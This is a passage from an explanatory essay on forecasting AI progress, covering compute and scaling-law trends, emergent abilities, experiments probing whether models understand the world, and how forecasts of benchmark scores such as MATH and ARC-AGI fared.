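The points on OpenAI's chart showed no sign of this. As with the early part of a logistic curve, the evidence for a ceiling had to come from outside the data, in this case from prices and budgets. It was available early. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

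Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already, but they were too pessimistic about what would follow. They thought congested communication between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and expected researchers to turn to better algorithms and narrower applications. But training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Their compute estimate for a hypothetical GPT-4 a hundred times the size of GPT-3 was more accurate, at 450,000 petaflop/s-days (3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP), less than twice Epoch's figure for the real GPT-4.

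The slower trend also depends on rising budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, based on rather vague statements by xAI. Epoch's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, while *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that they had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 for the most compute-intensive models. Starting from $490 million in 2025, training costs would reach today's US GDP of roughly $30 trillion in about 2034 at the faster rate and about 2038 at the slower one, so this trend must eventually slow too, though it can continue for longer.

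### Estimates for closed models

Developers of leading models now rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. When Epoch AI lacks details of the hardware or data, it estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When tested on such models, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch has more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5, from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

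Errors of this size are too small to make the 3.4-month doubling trend hold, but they matter for finer questions. A compute estimate derived from benchmark scores also cannot be used to show that compute explains benchmark scores, because the argument would be circular.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each trained with roughly a hundred times the compute of the model before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

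This applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 also fit a broader pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, yet most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much as GPT-4.

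Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Nobody can check this yet, because there are no public compute estimates for the closed flagship models of 2026. Epoch still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Compute growth may have slowed, or companies may just have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate it.

### From compute to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, and a loss of 1.7 to about 18%.

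Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in compute, provided the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more training text:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. On a chart with two logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and some of the trends they measured stayed straight over more than seven orders of magnitude.

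Because the exponent is small, doubling the compute cuts the loss by only 3.4% (2^(−0.05) = 0.966). Ten times the compute cuts it by 11%, and halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, loss falls by just under 8% a year and takes more than eight years to halve. Rapid growth in compute therefore produces a slow, steady improvement in loss. The formula doesn't measure how useful that improvement is, and a few per cent off the loss could matter a great deal to users or hardly at all.

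Kaplan and colleagues also showed that their law could not hold forever. It implied that compute would grow much faster than the amount of training text, and at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days it would predict a lower loss than their separate law for data allowed. They said this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Training GPT-3 already took more than a third of the estimated 10⁴ petaflop/s-days.

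Their advice on how to spend compute needed correcting sooner. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The recommendations differed partly because the earlier experiments had not adjusted the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, to the length of the training run.

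DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, with four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task, and by more than seven points on MMLU. Extrapolations from the power law had therefore assumed a particular training method, and a better method changed the trend.

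The new formula also has a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

with N for parameters and D for tokens. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third the cost of finite data. The floor of 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. For Gopher the formula gives 1.99 and for Chinchilla 1.94. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided equally, would bring the loss down to about 1.87, a cut of less than 4%, where the older law promised 11%.

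The floor is as hard to estimate as the ceiling of a logistic curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed some of the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper, refitted the same formula and got a floor of 1.82. They also found the original error bars implausibly narrow, because such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500.

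Extrapolating loss can still give good forecasts over a moderate distance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to accurately predict the final loss, without looking at partial results. A correct advance prediction is much stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, although outsiders can't repeat the check because OpenAI did not disclose the compute.

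OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on each group by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The same report also covers Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

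### From loss to abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects many cases in which extrapolation from small models would have failed. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, and then accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times Chinchilla's compute.

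*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of these jumps to how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. In the table, the error per token halves at each step.

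| Accuracy per token | Exact answers, 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 98.75% | 78% |

When per-token accuracy is 99%, 82% of answers are exactly right. Per-token accuracy (left column) improves smoothly, while the share of exact answers (right column) stays near zero and then climbs steeply. On a test with few questions, a 1% share may well show up as zero.

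Rylan Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, where no one had reported any, by choosing a suitably strict scoring rule.

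This is a convincing explanation of many jumps, and Wei and colleagues had mentioned exact match as a possible cause. But a forecaster still has to predict the right-hand column, because that is what matters to someone who needs a correct sum or a working program, and doing so requires knowing the per-token accuracy in advance and how errors combine. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scores.

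Rylan Schaeffer and other colleagues described a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Loss depends on the probability a model assigns to the right answer, but the test score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 30% to 40% and that of a tempting wrong one from 25% to 45%. Its loss on that question is lower, but it now picks the wrong answer.

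In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing results and found that test scores scaled predictably only 39% of the time. In the other cases, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the pattern.

Other results are more encouraging. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast, first from compute to the probability of the correct answer and then from that probability to the benchmark score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the final model's score. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues skipped the intermediate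 step and found that a simple power law relating compute to the logarithm of accuracy worked well on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

These findings are probably compatible. Krajewski and colleagues held the ratio of training text to model size fixed and used well-behaved benchmarks, and Meta forecast the performance of its own model, trained with its own recipe. A developer in that position can often predict a score, but an outsider who picks an arbitrary task and an unfamiliar model will probably fail.

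GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search, because of how it was trained. Most language models before late 2024 used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training, in which they learn to predict text, than for the later training that shapes how they use what they have learned. Kaplan and Hoffmann's scaling laws describe only pre-training. Developers then found that "reasoning" techniques, which train a model to work through a problem before it answers, made the later training far more effective. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques allowed developers to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model to produce GPT-5.

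## Direct tests of understanding

A lower loss or a higher exam score may reflect better understanding, but it may also reflect leaked questions or better guessing. Some researchers have therefore tried to test understanding directly, either by writing questions that seem to require knowledge of how the world works or by looking for a model of the world inside the network. Scores on such questions have sometimes risen very quickly, but high scores have not settled whether machines understand. Many of the results also come from a single point in time, which leaves little to extrapolate.

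### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. He called such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example.

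People usually interpret the pronoun without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know an object has to be smaller than its container. To block obvious shortcuts, Levesque had the examiner pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, will be right only half the time. He also excluded pairs that word associations could resolve. A sentence about a racecar that passed a school bus because it was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

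*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how machines beat the test. Several of these researchers had helped to create the test, and Kocijan had built the first system to score far above chance. The table shows their figures, except for the 2018 score, which comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| Date | Questions | Score |
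|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 similar pronoun questions | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 original sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of the originals | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | the same 273 | 90.1% |

Guessing gives 50%, and the sampling error on 60 questions is about six points, so the 2016 winner may have done no better than chance. By the end of 2019 machines had nearly beaten the test, though a line through the first two scores would have predicted almost no progress. As in Go, a new method had arrived. Most of the 2016 entrants relied on hand-written knowledge, while the 2019 systems started from language models already trained on large amounts of text.

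Researchers responded with a harder version called WinoGrande. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then used an algorithm to discard those that simple classifiers could solve from statistical clues. People scored 94% and the best model 79.1%. By 2021 a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2%.

After that, the scores are no longer a useful series. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2, which came out a year later. The decline in scores over time is not good evidence that machines were getting worse, because UNICORN had been trained specifically on common-sense questions, while GPT-4 saw only a few examples in its prompt. Later evaluations also often use a different set of WinoGrande questions, because the answers to the official test set are not public.

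Kocijan and colleagues concluded that machines had largely beaten the original challenge, but that this was little evidence of reliable common sense. Other researchers had found lenient scoring, leftover clues and leaked training data. Scores dropped significantly when those researchers corrected for these problems, though they tested only systems trained specifically for the task. At the time, models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation. Even WinoGrande had questions that gave away the answer, such as one about a waiter who couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the tablecloths were square".

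The challenge's creators had also assumed that because people seem to use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would need it too. They now considered this a mistake.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever techniques for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. He raised this objection eight years before any machine did well, so it was not a case of changing the standard after machines had met it. The objection explains why a high score is weak evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that today's models lack common sense.

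### A board inside the network

Another approach is to look for evidence of understanding inside the model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with each move written as a token such as "A4". Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The model learned to predict a legal next move, although its training data did not include the rules or a description of the board.

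The researchers then trained probes, small separate models that predict the state of each square from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the moves). The probes worked well, which means the network had built up information about the board. The result depends partly on how researchers describe the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a simple linear probe works if it labels discs as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

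*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the finding to seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. All of them reached up to 99% accuracy when the researchers matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network will use it for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving Othello-trained networks small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they reach the same position. An Othello-trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.703 on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708, so learning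 the game hadn't helped. Othello training did improve the scores of four other types of network.

When researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board often matched those on the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal, which was all its original training had required.

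### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that making legal moves is a weak test of understanding. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time without using any information about the board.

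They demonstrated the problem using taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the start and end points of real rides, wrote them as lists of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Almost every turn the three models predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

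The researchers then tested whether the models treated the same place consistently. If two routes to the same destination pass through the same intersection, they have the same legal continuations from there. The "same place" score below measures how well a model's output matches this rule, with 1 as a perfect score. The researchers also forced random detours on the models.

| Training routes | Same place | Valid routes, no detours | With detours at 1% of turns | With detours at 10% of turns |
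|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Next they reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

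Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the activations at each intersection to find a characteristic pattern for it. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. The model also used these patterns to choose its moves. When the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for a different intersection next to the destination, the model chose the correct move from the new position in 93% of trials, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection and 0% when they made no edit.

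They argue that the model has a good map but produces bad routes because it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current position weakens, it can confuse one intersection with another. This happens mostly when a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. Training rides typically began nine moves from their destination, while the pairs of intersections used to reconstruct the map were a median of 32 moves apart.

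As a check, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the same-place score from 0.52 to 0.69. The change removed about two-thirds of the invalid routes, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the shortfall in the same-place score. Losing its place therefore causes some of the model's errors, though this experiment doesn't show that it is the only cause.

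Beckmann and colleagues found no such map in the other two models, where they could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections. The 2024 conclusion therefore probably still holds for those two, though the answer depends somewhat on the method, since the earlier team's probes had located the taxi more than 90% of the time in all three models. Random walks may teach more of the map because they include turns that no efficient driver would take, but the model trained on them also had about three times as much training data as the next largest. The accuracy of the directions alone would not have shown any difference between the three models.

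The 2024 study also tested general language models on puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-3.5 solved 83% of them and GPT-4 solved all of them. GPT-4 was also better at telling different situations apart (0.56, up from 0.18), but it scored lower on treating equivalent situations alike (0.21, down from 0.33, with errors of about 0.05 on each). GPT-4 therefore appears to understand the puzzles better or worse than GPT-3.5 depending on which of these scores a forecaster plots.

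### Planets without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets, and Isaac Newton later found the force law that explains them. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force law. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

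The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with force strengths in 10,000 simulated systems and used software to find the formula that best described the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none resembled Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

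The comparison is not entirely fair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does. The transformer had only positions, rounded to roughly a seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and these may not be enough to work out the planet's mass. But missing information is probably not the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

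The experiment is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without having learned a general law. It tested only one small network with narrow training, so it can't show whether a much larger model trained on physics textbooks would apply Newton's law correctly.

### Physical intuition from video

Othello, taxi routes and simulated orbits are simple and have exact rules. Video tests come closer to measuring the everyday physical knowledge a machine would need to understand the world.

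One type of test borrows a method from research on infants. It shows a model possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and checks whether the model can tell them apart. The original IntPhys benchmark used very basic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) replaces them with photorealistic ones that include complex lighting, hidden objects and moving cameras. Making a test harder keeps it useful but interrupts any trend, because scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

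Another type of test has a video generator predict what happens next. For Physics-IQ, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, 2025) filmed 66 real experiments with things like falling objects, fluids and magnets. The model receives a description of the scene and a starting image or clip, and has to generate the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real recording in where, when and how strongly things move. Even real experiments vary when repeated, so the researchers filmed each one twice. A model scores 100 points if its videos match the first take as well as the second take does.

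Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited this benchmark and found problems in 57.6% of its samples. Some prompts were wrong or vague. When one described a stationary rubber duck on a table, the model Wan 2.2 generated a hand that came in and touched it. In other samples, the score counted movement unrelated to the experiment. After they fixed these problems, six video models scored between 25.3 and 34.8 out of 100, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. All six were far from matching reality, although the benchmark can also penalise a video for showing a different outcome that is physically possible.

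These scores compare six models at one time, not successive models over several years. The only comparison across dates is for OpenAI's Sora 2, which scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 and averaged 12.7 in April 2026, with the same prompts and scoring. Better prompts doubled the April score to 25.3, mainly by reducing unwanted camera movement. A moving camera changes almost every part of the picture, so much of the drop may have had little to do with physics. Developers can also change a model they run on their own servers without changing its name. A chart of the two original scores labelled "physical understanding" would show a collapse within six months, which could mislead forecasters.

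### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) describes a failure in which a language model defines a concept correctly but cannot apply it. For example, a model might explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is and then write a verse in which the wrong lines rhyme. Ordinary exams can miss this failure. The term "Potemkin" refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

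The researchers argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways. An examiner can't test every use of a concept, but she can ask a few "keystone questions" that people rarely answer correctly unless they understand it. A machine that misunderstands in other ways can answer all of these and still fail elsewhere, so the same exam score is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person.

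Mancoridis and colleagues describe such failures as pervasive in the models they tested. Newer models may fail less often, but to measure how fast they are improving, researchers would have to score definitions and applications separately for each generation. Tracking definitions alone would exaggerate progress if applications lagged behind, and would miss progress in applications if definitions were already nearly perfect.

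### What would count as understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether language models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. They conclude that researchers need to distinguish "different modes of understanding", and that machines may understand things differently from people. Experiments so far support these distinctions, because the same network can pass one test and fail another.

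Some people define understanding as successful behaviour. *Understanding Understanding* takes roughly this position, and optionally requires satisfactory explanations as well as answers. This standard is no higher for machines than for people, whose minds nobody can inspect either, but the result depends on which questions the examiner picks. Winograd schemas proved too narrow. Requiring explanations would not fully solve the problem, since a model with Potemkin understanding explains a concept correctly and then misuses it.

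Others look for an internal model of the world. Both sides of the taxi dispute do this, but they define such a model differently. Vafa and colleagues (2024) count a network as having recovered the street map if it accepts exactly the routes that are possible on the real one, so every illegal turn counts against the map. Beckmann and colleagues require the network's internal structure to match the streets and the network to use that structure to choose its moves. By their definition, the random-walk model has a map and sometimes uses it badly, as a person can know a city and still get lost. More data on the model's errors would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about whether understanding requires using the map reliably.

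Beckmann and colleagues propose studying separate abilities instead of asking whether a network "has" a world model. In one training run they followed, the network learned which moves were legal and which direction led to the destination before it could reliably identify its location. If larger systems also develop unevenly, extrapolating a single curve would not capture their understanding, because different abilities may improve at different times.

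Some people think that understanding requires consciousness, or a connection between words and the world, as well as the right behaviour and internal structure. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning, because nothing connects the words to the things they refer to. If they are right, even a perfect test score would not show that such a system understood what it read. Defenders of language models can reply that Othello-GPT learned about a board from lists of moves alone, although a board is much simpler to reconstruct than the world. Bender and Koller's argument is also harder to apply to newer models that learn from images and video as well as text.

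## Benchmark scores that outran their forecasts

Developers report scores on ordinary benchmarks with each new model, which gives forecasters a series to extend that direct tests of understanding rarely provide. Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict these scores, and the forecasts have mostly been too low, some by a wide margin. New methods explain much of the gap. Progress is also hard to see in percentage scores while a model still fails nearly every question, and some scores rose for reasons other than better ability.

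### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave full probability distributions, and such platforms typically set payouts so that forecasters can expect to earn the most by stating their true beliefs. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, or about $20 per forecast when divided among 60 to 70 people and four years.

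| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the range forecasters had considered 90% likely. Only the CIFAR-10 score rose less than they expected.

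The largest error was on MATH, whose problems require a written answer rather than a choice from a list. The best score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. The best score came within two points of that forecast in the first year.

Google published its Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the 2022 forecasts resolved, and raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The size of the miss in 2022 was therefore partly luck, but the forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been far too low.

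Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job, since the prizes were small and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But he also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that MATH scores would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

A better explanation is that the forecasters had very little to extrapolate from, since only a couple of models had attempted MATH. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and wrote that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. Google then combined a large model with better methods. It trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. A similar jump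 had happened earlier on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication.

### Later forecasts

In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast benchmark scores for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares his forecasts with other people's. The record on MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their MMLU median was 72.5% when Steinhardt looked in July 2022, and he pointed out that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%.

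Steinhardt had looked at trends, but he had also listed specific ways models might improve and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he forgot an important one, which was that larger models would also train on more data. Two questions are too few to show that this method beats plain extrapolation, but it did let him check his reasoning as well as his final number.

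In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). As a group, the superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024, although it had already reached 50%. Some of them seem to have missed the news about Minerva. The specialists' forecasts were higher, but the institute later found that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a test of reading long texts.

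In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The evidence for this apparent error of almost five years is limited. The problem set changes over time, so later models could score lower if it gets harder, although the institute will count 33% as the minimum when it resolves the question. A reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The expert forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was off by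 three. The sampling error on a score of 5 out of 15 is nearly two problems. When many models attempt such a short test, the best score is also likely to include some luck.

Other forecasts were closer or erred in the opposite direction. An Open Philanthropy review of Metaculus forecasts cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too fast. A survey described in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts were about right on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). The medians were close on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) and OSWorld (operating a computer), and 20 points too low on Cybench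 (cybersecurity). The respondents had volunteered for a survey about AI progress, and some answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, so they may have expected faster progress than most people did. Still, forecasters can evidently get benchmark scores roughly right a year ahead.

### ARC-AGI's flat years and sudden jumps

In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a system could work out an unfamiliar rule with little help from memorised knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people quickly see the rule in one public task, where the first grid has green outlines on a black background and every area fully enclosed by an outline turns yellow in the second.

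Language models made almost no progress on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its much more capable successor GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. According to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. A straight line through the two earlier scores would not have reached 76% until about 2081. With much more computing power, o3 passed the benchmark's human baseline of 85%. o3 was a reasoning model, so this was another case of a new method breaking a trend.

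Chollet said at the time that ARC-AGI-1 was becoming saturated, meaning that the best systems were scoring too high for it to separate them. Cheaper solutions, some using brute-force search, could reach 81%, so a high score didn't require the kind of reasoning he had hoped to measure.

The harder *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the same format. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, released it that March. Ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits, although at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. eWeek reported that people averaged 60%, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 a task. In May the best score was still 3.0%. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 the record reached 84.6%, a rise that the scores from the first two months gave no reason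 to expect.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Their score depends on which levels they complete and how many actions they need compared with people. On its launch page, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI, and an April revision of its technical paper put the best model at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

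The 100% figure for humans means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI estimated from the logs of ARC Prize's human testers that the average person scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% comes from a different set of games, so we can't conclude that it beats the average person, but its score looks closer to human performance than it does when compared only with 100%.

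Systems took about five years to pass 80% on ARC-AGI-1 but eleven months on ARC-AGI-2. Extrapolating from this difference could also mislead, because the benchmarks measure different things and developers gave ARC-AGI-2 far more attention than ARC-AGI-1 received for most of its life.

### The 99.9% result

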